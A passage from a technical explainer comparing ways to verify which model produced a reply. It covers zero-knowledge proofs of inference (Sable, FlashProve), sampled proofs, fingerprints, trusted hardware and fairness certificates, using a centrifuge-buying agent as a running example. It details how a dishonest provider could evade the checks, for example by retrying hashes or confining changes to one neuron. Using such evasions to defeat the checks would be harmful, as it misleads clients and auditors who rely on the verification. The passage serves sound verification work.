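| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s on one core |
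| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | – | – |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 121.8 s | – | – |
| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100, 24 CPU cores | 1,024 | 59 s | 18.8 MB | 21 s on one thread |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100, 24 CPU cores | 24 × 1,024 | 221–226 s | 18.8 MB each | 21 s each on one thread |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the rows are not a ranking. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the computation. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the current system for models whose weights are already public. However, a Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the rule that ended it, and any random choices used to generate it. FlashProve hides the weights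 but proves less about the reply.

The security levels also differ. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable's underlying interactive proof, while ZKProof's handbook calls for about 128 bits of security in non-interactive proofs.

Solberg divides proving time by token count and parameter count, and finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of newer hardware.

Solberg compared Sable's surrogate, a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, with the ordinary 16-bit model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two chose the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's surrogate differs from its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Such differences do not necessarily make a model worse at tasks. Solberg reports that Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points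 of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmark.

### How FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops similar proofs for blockchains. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick compressed to about 4 bits per weight. Meta publishes Maverick's weights, but the proofs conceal them as they would for a secret model.

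The provider first commits to the model's weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes, is done once per model, and produces a 6.5 MB commitment that each client downloads. The provider then answers requests as usual and makes the proofs afterwards. A client can check a proof without a GPU in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

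Maverick is a mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. About 16 billion of the 400.7 billion parameters, or 4%, are active for each token. The prover only has to account for the multiplications that took place, so its work grows with the number of active parameters.

Using fewer parameters per token does not automatically reduce proving time in proportion. Solberg also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for this model, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Proving took about 30% less time, although the model used about 90% fewer active parameters. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve is 6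 to 11 times faster than Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The model's weights also do not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU, which has 80 GB. Even compressed, they take up 232 GB, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). FlashProve keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and sends them to the GPU one segment at a time. The GPU runs that part of the model, encodes the data for the proof, and discards the segment before the next arrives. This method needs only one GPU, but the host needs about 290 GB of memory.

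Loading weights for a single request is wasteful, so FlashProve proves requests in batches. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the measured speeds:

| Requests in batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

The last two columns are calculated from the speeds, assuming 1,024 tokens per request. Proving takes about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request, a formula that fits all three rows to within about 6%. The prover probably spends most of the fixed 52 seconds loading and encoding weights, which it does once per batch. At 24 requests, the fixed time is already down to about 2 seconds per request, so larger batches gain little. According to FlashProve's performance guide, batches of 64 are also unreliable on 80 GB cards.

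### What one FlashProve proof covers

The speed of 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens that the model processes, including the prompt. By default, Solberg explains, a proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and confirms only one output token, the one to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability of coming next. At full speed, one GPU therefore confirms 24 output tokens every 221 seconds.

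An optional setting checks every token of a finished reply in a single proof. One pass over the reply is enough because a language model produces a prediction at each position in the text it reads. The test is looser than requiring every token to be the most likely one, which would reject many honest replies. If the surrogate's and the served model's choices differed at 6.8% of positions, independently, they would match throughout a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand times.

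FlashProve does not check random sampling, the common practice of choosing among several likely tokens by chance. It also accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. In the centrifuge example, an operator could cut off the agent's message before a sentence mentioning the delivery fee, and the proof would still pass.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to surrogates altogether. Ordinary serving diverges from the whole-number surrogate on long texts and when two tokens are almost equally likely, so an honest provider sometimes cannot produce a proof. These failures depend on the hidden weights and intermediate values, so each one reveals a little about them. Song proposes proving random samples of the floating-point computation instead. An operator could also avoid the divergence by serving the surrogate itself, as Solberg intends for Sable, and accepting any loss of accuracy.

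### What the computer-checked proofs cover

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so clients would normally use a faster C++ verifier, which gave the same result on every test proof.

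According to 杨, Lean code makes up 95.2% of the project's repository, or nearly 400 MB, and Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on the code and the papers. Nobody needs to read all of the proofs, because Lean checks each step. But a person does have to check that the definitions and theorems describe the intended system, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

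FlashProve exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. Pogorelec writes that Anthropic does not promise that they match. The developers provide an interactive tool for comparing them. None of the prover's code has been formally verified.

The unverified parts put different people at risk. A bug in the C++ verifier could make it accept a false statement, which would harm the client. In an important case, the client could guard against this by also running the Lean verifier. A bug in the prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights through the proofs, for example if the random numbers that mask the weights were predictable. That would harm the provider, and verification would not detect it because the proofs would still be valid. A company with weights worth billions of dollars would want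 an independent audit of the prover before publishing millions of proofs.

### Doubts about the baseline

FlashProve's 70- to 95-fold overhead is relative to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time overall and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Since FlashProve handles 111 tokens a second, vLLM must have handled roughly 8,000 to 10,500 per GPU.

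A model reaches such speeds only during prefill, when it processes many tokens of existing text at once. Song describes the comparison as one with prefill. Generating a reply is slower because each token has to wait for the one before it. Prefill is a reasonable baseline for the prover, which also works on finished text. But an operator pays for generation as well, so proofs would multiply its total GPU bill by less than 72.

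Other choices may understate the overhead. The comparison counts GPU time but not the prover's 24 CPU cores and 290 GB of host memory. Serving software also keeps improving. NVIDIA made Maverick four times as fast on its newer Blackwell chips through software changes alone. If vLLM became four times as fast on the H100 and FlashProve did not improve, an overhead of 72 would become 288, even though the proofs would take the same GPU time as before. Provers are at an earlier stage of development and may well improve faster than serving software.

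Solberg's overhead ratio of 41 to 50 for Sable is relative to his own program for running the whole-number model. FlashProve's overhead has a different baseline, so Solberg's figure does not show that Sable has lower overhead than FlashProve relative to ordinary serving.

杨 quotes a 5,500-fold speedup over traditional methods, but a good part of any such gap may come from the choice of a mixture-of-experts model. A system that had to prove all 400 billion of Maverick's parameters would do about 25 times as many multiplications as one that proves only the active ones. GPU-seconds per request are a more dependable measure than such ratios.

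### The cost of one reply

A full batch of 24 requests, each with a prompt and reply totaling 1,024 tokens (about 750 words), takes 221 to 226 GPU-seconds to prove, or about 9.3 per request. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each proof costs about 0.8 cents. For Sable, Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or 1.6 cents per 1,024.

This assumes the optional setting, in which one proof covers the whole reply. Under the default setting, confirming each token of a 500-token reply would take 500 proofs and about 78 minutes of GPU time, and would cost nearly $4.

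A service with a million such requests a day would need about 108 H100s for proofs alone, compared with one or two to process the same text without proofs. It would send almost 19 terabytes of proofs a day, and clients would need about 240 processor cores running continuously to check them all.

The commitment would also need replacing, because each batch of proofs uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, or a little over two weeks for this service. An operator that proved requests one at a time would reach the limit after only 688,127 requests. Making a new commitment takes only another 39 minutes of computing, but clients could not tell from it whether the weights were still the same, so the operator would have to prove that separately.

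Batching makes proofs cheaper but slower to arrive. The client can read the reply at once, but the proof takes over 200 seconds after its batch starts. On a busy machine, a request also waits for the previous batch to finish, which adds about 110 seconds on average. This delay hardly matters for an audit at the end of the month, but in the centrifuge sale, the seller would wait five or six minutes to learn that the €9,400 offer came from the committed model. The operator could prove that offer on its own in about a minute for 5 cents instead of 0.8, which is easily worth paying on a purchase of that size.

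### Which limits matter most

The first limit for a buying agent is context length, the amount of text a model can take into account. FlashProve supports at most 1,024 tokens for the client's instructions, the seller's messages and the agent's reply combined, and an ordinary exchange of emails would exceed that. Sable reaches 16,384 tokens but does not hide the weights. Attestable, a startup, announced a system in August 2026 that handles about the same length on one H100, but noze notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

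Longer contexts take more time per token to prove, because a model's attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of Sable's computation, or about 199 of the 398 seconds. Scaling down from there gives about 62 seconds for 4,096 tokens, close to the 63 seconds per text that Solberg measured when he proved four such texts together. Scaling up to 131,072 tokens, which an agent could reach after a day of correspondence, gives about four hours on one GPU, or $12 per proof at $3 an hour.

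Sable needs up to 188 GB of host memory and FlashProve needs about 290 GB. These amounts are ordinary for a data center but far more than a personal computer has. This memory requirement is practical for proofs about secret models, since their owners already run data centers.

Proof size matters mainly to clients. FlashProve's 18.8 MB proof is several thousand times the size of the reply it verifies, but a laptop can download it in seconds. Sable's proofs range from 111 to 500 MB, which Solberg considers acceptable for auditors. He plans to shrink them by recursion, in which a second proof shows that the first has been checked, but he has built only some of the parts so far.

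## Cheaper checks and what they give up

A full proof of inference covers the whole-number surrogate, but providers normally serve the floating-point model, and the two sometimes give different answers. A client can therefore hold a valid proof about a model that only approximates the one she paid for. Several other methods check the served model itself, usually with much less computation, but they require the verifier to hold the weights, trust a chip maker, or tolerate some wrong computation.

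### How rounding separates the two models

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the result depends on the order in which it adds them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traced that order to the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the GPU handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always took the most likely token.

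The surrogate rounds differently from the floating-point model, and how much this harms its output depends on how many bits it keeps. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) first converted a small model, TinyLlama, using 12 bits for the values passed between layers, and the converted model produced nonsense. Using about 24 bits fixed this. The surrogate then chose the same most likely token as the floating-point model at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a set of Wikipedia articles.

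Near-ties are a particular problem. Suppose the buying agent offers €9,400 because the floating-point model scores that price at 5.01 and €9,500 at 5.00. A rounding error of 0.02 in the surrogate can reverse that order. The operator then cannot prove its €9,400 offer, because soundness rules out a proof that the surrogate chose that price. The seller sees only that the proof is missing and cannot tell this apart from fraud.

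Such failures also leak information. Song calculates that one failure per million replies is enough to break strict zero knowledge against someone who sends about a million requests.

### Fixing the order or allowing for the error

An operator that does not want to serve the surrogate can instead make its own floating-point results repeatable. Cankaya found that common serving software gives results identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stay the same. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel sums arrive in an unpredictable order.

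Special software can also make the result independent of the batch size. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 models. Repeatable results let a second party compare outputs exactly. They help a zero-knowledge prover less, because it would still have to reproduce every rounding step. Surrogates are meant to avoid that work.

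FlashProve-Next, Song's system, allows the rounding within limits that the provider commits to in a "rounding contract". The contract sets how far the output of each kind of operation may differ from the exact result. The proof takes the inputs that the serving software actually used for an operation, computes the exact result, and checks that the recorded output is within the limit. The next check starts from the recorded output, so errors do not accumulate across checks.

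Frequent checks were necessary. When Song checked the model Qwen3-0.6B only at the boundaries between layers, the typical permitted error grew to about 10⁸⁸ times the change the layer made, so any output would have passed.

Song tested a check on each operation, and honest runs of two small models stayed within the limits in all 392,928 blocks of computation. But with the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results for two kinds of operation in Qwen3-0.6B fell outside the limits, some by a factor of 31. Stricter settings fixed this and slowed serving by 1% to 3%. If a provider overlooks such a setting, its honest proofs fail, but the mistake does not help a dishonest proof pass.

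### Checking a random sample

FlashProve-Next saves work by proving only part of the computation:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens.
2. It answers a request as usual and records the intermediate values.
3. It commits to that record.
4. A hash of the commitment selects random blocks of computation and random tokens, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that these are correct.

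The provider has to fix its record before it learns which parts the proof will cover. If a fraction s of the computation is bad, one random sample misses the bad part with probability 1 − s, and k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching it is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Bad fraction s | Samples needed for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
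| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

A provider that secretly runs a smaller model gets most of the computation wrong, so checking a few sampled steps exposes it. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the share of steps that are wrong, so a small sample will usually miss a single wrong step in a long computation.

A 99% chance of detection is also too low for a non-interactive proof, because the provider can retry in private until the hash selects only good blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and aims to keep the chance that any succeeds below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the computation is bad, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k samples, so 104 samples would just meet the target. Song uses 105 to leave room for other sources of error. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools (the processing of the prompt, the processing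 of the reply, and the choice of each token), or 315 in all.

The threshold of one half is public, so a provider could skip just under half the work in every reply and stay outside Song's guarantee. Below the threshold, the chance of catching bad computation falls gradually as the bad fraction shrinks. If 10% of a pool is bad, 105 samples miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a determined provider could make that many. If the operator altered one token of a 500-token reply, such as a digit of the price, the bad fraction would be 0.2%, and the samples would catch it 19% of the time on a single attempt.

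A client could insist on a threshold of 10%. That takes 691 samples per pool, and Song expects the proof to cost 6.6 times as much. The client could also prevent retries by supplying a random number to select the samples only once she holds the provider's commitment. Song thinks 51 samples per pool would then be enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee, but the proof would convince a court only if the client could show that her number came after the commitment.

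Proofs that use sampling are still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a proof with 153 samples took 570 seconds on one GPU, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. FlashProve needs about a minute for a request to a model more than 600 times larger, but it does not cover hidden instructions or random token choices. Song has also not finished the argument that the sampled proof is zero-knowledge. To keep total computation near that of serving, Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies.

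Lim and Yong apply sampling to a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, but they keep the surrogate and give up secrecy. They divide the computation into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the values that pass between chunks, then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and three random ones. This took 1,259 seconds on a CPU. The verifier took 46 seconds and did not need the model's weights.

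A single bad chunk among the other 161 has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of being selected in each audit. If the fault persists, 37 independent audits would have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 would have a 95% chance. An auditor who becomes suspicious of a reply can demand more chunks under the same commitments, up to all 163.

### Milliseconds instead of minutes

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses no proof system. The provider commits to every activation, the value each neuron outputs. The client picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the provider reveals that neuron's weights and the activations that feed into it. The client recomputes the neuron's value, then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check until reaching the input.

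A simpler test that checks scattered neurons would often miss a model substitution, because similar models behave almost alike in their early layers and differ mostly in the late ones. A path from output to input always crosses the late layers, and it links the answer to the client's question.

Anchuri and colleagues timed their method and zkLLM on the same desktop GPU, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The zkLLM proof size comes from the zkLLM paper.

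| | Random-path check | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms | 388.3 s |
| Proof size | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Checking time | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

The provider's work falls by a factor of about 67,000, while the proof becomes 19 times larger. The guarantee is also weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it other-model soundness, which means the check detects a provider that runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's real activations. In their experiments, the chat and base versions of Llama 2 differed measurably along every path tested. They also tried to forge activations that would match the committed weights, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. These experiments used only about 25 short texts, and Anchuri and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may exist.

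A provider that can forge anything could confine its changes to one neuron. In a layer of N neurons, a random path crosses that neuron with probability 1/N. Layers in this model have at least 4,096 neurons, so one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. A 50% chance of detection would take about 2,800 paths, or nearly 10 GB of data at 3.4 MB per path.

Each check reveals some of the weights, so the method is not zero-knowledge. After several thousand checks, a client could hold a large share of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge, which should take far less computation than proving the whole network, but they have not built this. A secure non-interactive version is also an open problem, so for now the check convinces only the person who chose the path.

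### Running the model again

A verifier who holds the weights can check a reply by running the model herself on the finished text. This takes one pass and is three to five times as fast as generating the text, according to Karvonen and colleagues. It is hard, though, to tell harmless rounding differences from a real change.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's activations for every 32 new tokens. The verifier recomputes the activations and checks them against the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues report, however, that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantization, which means storing weights at lower precision to save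 money.

Activation-DiFR fingerprints a model's activations by compressing them with a random projection. After two tokens, it separated 4-bit versions of models from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

All such fingerprints show that the committed model processed a text, but they don't show that the model wrote it. A provider could have a person or another model write "we offer €9,400", run the committed model over those words, and send the matching fingerprint.

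Token-DiFR checks the choice of each token. Most serving software adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier share the seed that generates the noise, they should nearly always choose the same token, and in the tests they agreed more than 98% of the time. Suppose the verifier's highest totals are 5.30 for one token and 5.29 for another. If the provider chose the second token, it probably rounded differently. If it chose a token with a total of 3.00, the cause was probably something other than rounding. The verifier averages the gap between the highest total and the chosen token's total over many tokens, then compares the result with runs known to be honest.

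This method detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, and the provider had to send only its reply. But variation between honest runs can hide small changes. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two types of GPU, they found it hard to detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's replies.

An exact re-run allows no margin of error. Cankaya proposes that providers report the conditions of each run, including the batch size, which adds one whole number per step. The verifier then either reproduces the result bit for bit or rejects it. The verifier does not need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. Cankaya has in mind rival states checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement, where a cheat might hide messages or extra computation within any margin of error.

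*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a client who also wants to hide her prompt from the provider. It builds on private inference, in which the provider computes on a prompt it cannot read. The client inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt, and a trusted party has published the model's correct scores for them. The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on all of them.

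In tests by Pal and colleagues, honest rounding moved the scores by at most 10.9 units in total, while a single step of further training moved them by at least 471. They also propose a version with added noise, which ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This version is still slow, because they estimate that zero-knowledge proofs take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference. Both versions assume that the weights are public.

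### Trusting the chip

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote user checks what is running inside. At launch, the hardware measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's version also covers the GPU and encrypts the traffic between the chips.

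The buying agent's measured program could check that the weights it loads match the weight commitment, then sign every reply. The seller would not have the weights or the client's limit. The signature would cover the floating-point model as served, including random token choices and conversations of any length the model can handle.

Confidential inference reduces throughput only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the loss at less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

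In return, the seller has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. According to the same survey, chip designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack for speed, so users must also trust the cloud company to guard the machines. If the operator runs the agent in its own data center, the party the client wants to check has physical access to the machines. Renting them from an independent cloud company reduces that problem. Song adds that the protocol works only on particular chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

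### Choosing a check

| Method | Verifier must hold | Verifier must trust | Error tolerated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (FlashProve) | Weight commitment | Cryptography, checking software | None, but only for the surrogate | 70–95 times the GPU time of inference |
| Sampled proof (FlashProve-Next) | Weight commitment | Cryptography, checking software | Bad computation below a public threshold | About 103 times inference, on a small model |
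| Random-path check | Weight commitment | That a cheat would simply run another model | Changes to a few neurons | Milliseconds, and 3.4 MB per check |
| Fingerprint or shared seed | Weights, prompt and reply (and the seed) | Nobody else, if she runs the model herself | Anything that resembles honest rounding | One more pass through the model |
| Exact re-run | Weights, prompt, reply and conditions of the run | Nobody else, if she runs the model herself | None | One more pass, or a slow emulation |
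| Trusted hardware | Manufacturer's public key | Chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | None, if the hardware is secure | 4–8% of throughput |

When the weights are public, few checks are better than re-running the model. Many companies host the same open models, and their quality varies. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of hosts of the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool use matched the reference only 61% to 72% of the time. A customer can already test such a host by asking for the most likely token at each step and comparing the output with that of her own copy. For a secret model, an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could do the same, but would also see the prompts.

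The random-path check suits a regulator who can send thousands of test questions and fine a provider for one failure, provided the weights are public or the provider is willing to reveal them. FlashProve-Next is aimed at companies that sell access to secret models and whose customers worry more about being given a cheaper model than about one altered word. It would be the better choice for those companies if its cost fell.

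In the centrifuge negotiation, the seller fears an altered price. The emails would outgrow FlashProve's context limit, so the operator could run the negotiation on rented trusted hardware and add a full proof for the final offer if the seller doesn't trust the chip maker. The prompt for that offer would have to fit within the limit. The operator would also have to generate the offer with the surrogate, because otherwise a near-tie between two prices could leave the offer without a proof.

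## Experiments that certify a model's properties or training

The checks described so far show which model produced a reply, but the operator in the centrifuge example promised that its agent never pays above the client's limit. A property proof can come closer to establishing such a promise, because it covers the committed weights rather than one deal. How close it comes depends on whether the condition applies to a fixed list of test cases, the weights themselves, or every input in some region. Most experiments so far deal with fairness and robustness, because researchers can already write both as formulas.

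### A fixed list of test cases

The simplest property proof scores the committed model on a public dataset. For fairness, one common score is statistical parity, the gap between two groups in how often the model says yes:

Δ = |P(yes | group 0) − P(yes | group 1)|.

If a lender's model approves 60% of the men in the dataset and 45% of the women, Δ is 0.15.

Such a proof amounts to one proof of inference for every person in the dataset. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) timed this proof on Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people whose income level the model predicts. For a small three-layer network, it took 40 seconds on one laptop core. They also timed their own version of OATH, a system by Franzese and colleagues in which an auditor demands proofs for only a sample of the model's decisions. Proving 7,600 decisions took 5.8 seconds.

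The same method would work for a large language model. At FlashProve's speed for full batches, the operator could cover the 1,000 practice negotiations from the earlier example in about 2.6 GPU-hours, or about $8, if each fit within 1,024 tokens. But a model that passes on published cases may still fail on new ones, so researchers have looked for conditions that cover more than a list of cases.

### A certificate for one applicant

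A bank's customer may care less about averages than about whether her gender affected her own application. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, gave each applicant a personal certificate for this. It consists of a number ε, and it guarantees that

f(x) = f(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the bank's model, x* is the applicant's data, and the distance ignores sensitive features such as gender. If the bank turned her down and ε is 0.5, it would also turn down any man whose other data differ from hers by at most 0.5. A larger ε is a stronger guarantee.

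To compute ε, the bank sets the sensitive features to each possible value in turn. For each value, it measures how far the applicant's other data would have to move to change the decision, and it reports the smallest of these distances. This turns the fairness question into a question about robustness, which researchers had already studied.

FairProof handles networks of ReLU neurons. ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. Each pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of inputs, within which the network is a linear formula. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and keeps crossing the nearest side into the next region until it reaches a side where the decision changes. Proving the exact distance to each side would take a lot of computation, so FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane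 that contains the side, which is never larger. The reported ε may therefore understate the model's fairness but never overstates it.

Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers, the largest with eight neurons in the first layer and two in the second. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applications, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to generate and was 43.5 kB. Models trained to overfit, which earlier research had found to be less fair, received lower values of ε than regularised ones. Each proof reveals how many sides the search crossed, which leaks a little information about the model.

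The method cannot scale much further, because the bank must find a sample point in every region that exists before it serves any customer. Ten neurons have at most 1,024 on/off patterns, but forty have up to about a trillion.

### Bounding unfairness from the weights

FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues, computes an upper limit on the gap between two groups without using the test cases or the regions. It uses the weights and a few summary statistics about the people in each group. For each feature, such as income, these are the distance between the two groups' averages (δ) and the largest distance between any person and their own group's average (Δₓ). The verifier might take these statistics from a census, or the owner of a private dataset could prove them.

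Logistic regression, the simplest model FairZK covers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The gap between the groups' average scores is at most

¼ · |w · δ| + ½ · (|w| · Δₓ),

where w is the list of weights and |w| is the same list without minus signs. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve that converts sums into scores. The first term covers the difference between the groups' averages, and the second allows for the spread within each group.

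Suppose a lender's model has weights of 2 for income and 1 for savings. The two groups' averages differ by 0.1 for income and 0.2 for savings, and everyone is within 1 of their own group's average income and within 3 of its average savings. The first term is ¼ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.1, and the second is ½ × (2 + 3) = 2.5, so the proved limit on the gap is 2.6. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap could never exceed 1 anyway.

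In practice, too, the proved limit was above 1 for all 18 models that Zhang and colleagues trained on three datasets. The table gives their results for the Adult dataset, where the two groups are men and women.

| Model | Measured gap | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no fairness measures | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Logistic regression, some | 0.074 | 8.87 |
| Logistic regression, most | 0.048 | 1.17 |
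| Neural network, no fairness measures | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| Neural network, some | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Neural network, most | 0.007 | 54.79 |

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. In all six groups of three models, the order of the scores matched the order of the measured gaps. But the score is a coarse guide. Between the last two networks in the table, the measured gap fell by a factor of more than 13, while the score fell by only 4%. The terms in the formula also inspired the training methods that made the models fairer, so the agreement may be weaker for models made fair in other ways.

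The formula also limits the gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman scores 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02, but a lender that approves scores above 0.5 would approve all of the men and none of the women.

For a neural network, FairZK applies a similar formula layer by layer, each time multiplying the limit by the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. These factors compound across layers, which is one reason the limits for networks are much looser than those for logistic regression.

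Computing a spectral norm inside a proof is slow, so the prover computes it outside and proves that the answer is right. The norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of a related matrix, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. For example, if the related matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. A prover who wanted a better score could understate the norm by listing the second direction and its factor twice and leaving out the first, and each entry would still be correct. The proof therefore also requires all the listed directions to be at right angles to one another, which rules out repeats. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this method is 1,045 times faster than proving the whole calculation.

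FairZK took 0.47 seconds to prove the score of the small Adult network, compared with 40 seconds using the full dataset and 5.8 using the sample. If the summary statistics come from a private dataset, proving them takes another 13.6 seconds, which makes FairZK slower than using the sample for this network. Its advantage grows with the size of the model. For a network with 47 million parameters, one laptop core produced the proof in 343 seconds and checked it in 16. The proof was 1.2 GB. OATH would take an estimated 115 days for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

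### Bounding every input in a region

FairZK's bounds are loose partly because they have to hold for a whole population. CROWN, a 2018 algorithm, computes bounds on a network's output over a small region of inputs and tracks how the output depends on the input.

Take a toy agent whose only input, x, measures how hard the seller is bargaining, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its output, y, is the client's limit minus the agent's offer, in thousands of euros:

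y = 4 − ReLU(2x + 1).

The agent keeps its promise as long as y is never negative. CROWN can show this without trying every x:

1. Call the ReLU's input z = 2x + 1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, z lies between −1 and 3.
2. At the ends of that range, ReLU(z) is 0 and 3. ReLU bends upward, so between the ends it stays on or below the straight line that joins them: ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1).
3. Substituting z = 2x + 1 gives ReLU(z) ≤ 1.5x + 1.5, so y ≥ 2.5 − 1.5x.
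4. The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 1.

The offer is therefore always at least €1,000 below the limit. In a larger network, CROWN bounds every neuron with an upper and a lower line, then substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the input.

The straight lines can also make a safe model look unsafe. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is

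y = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

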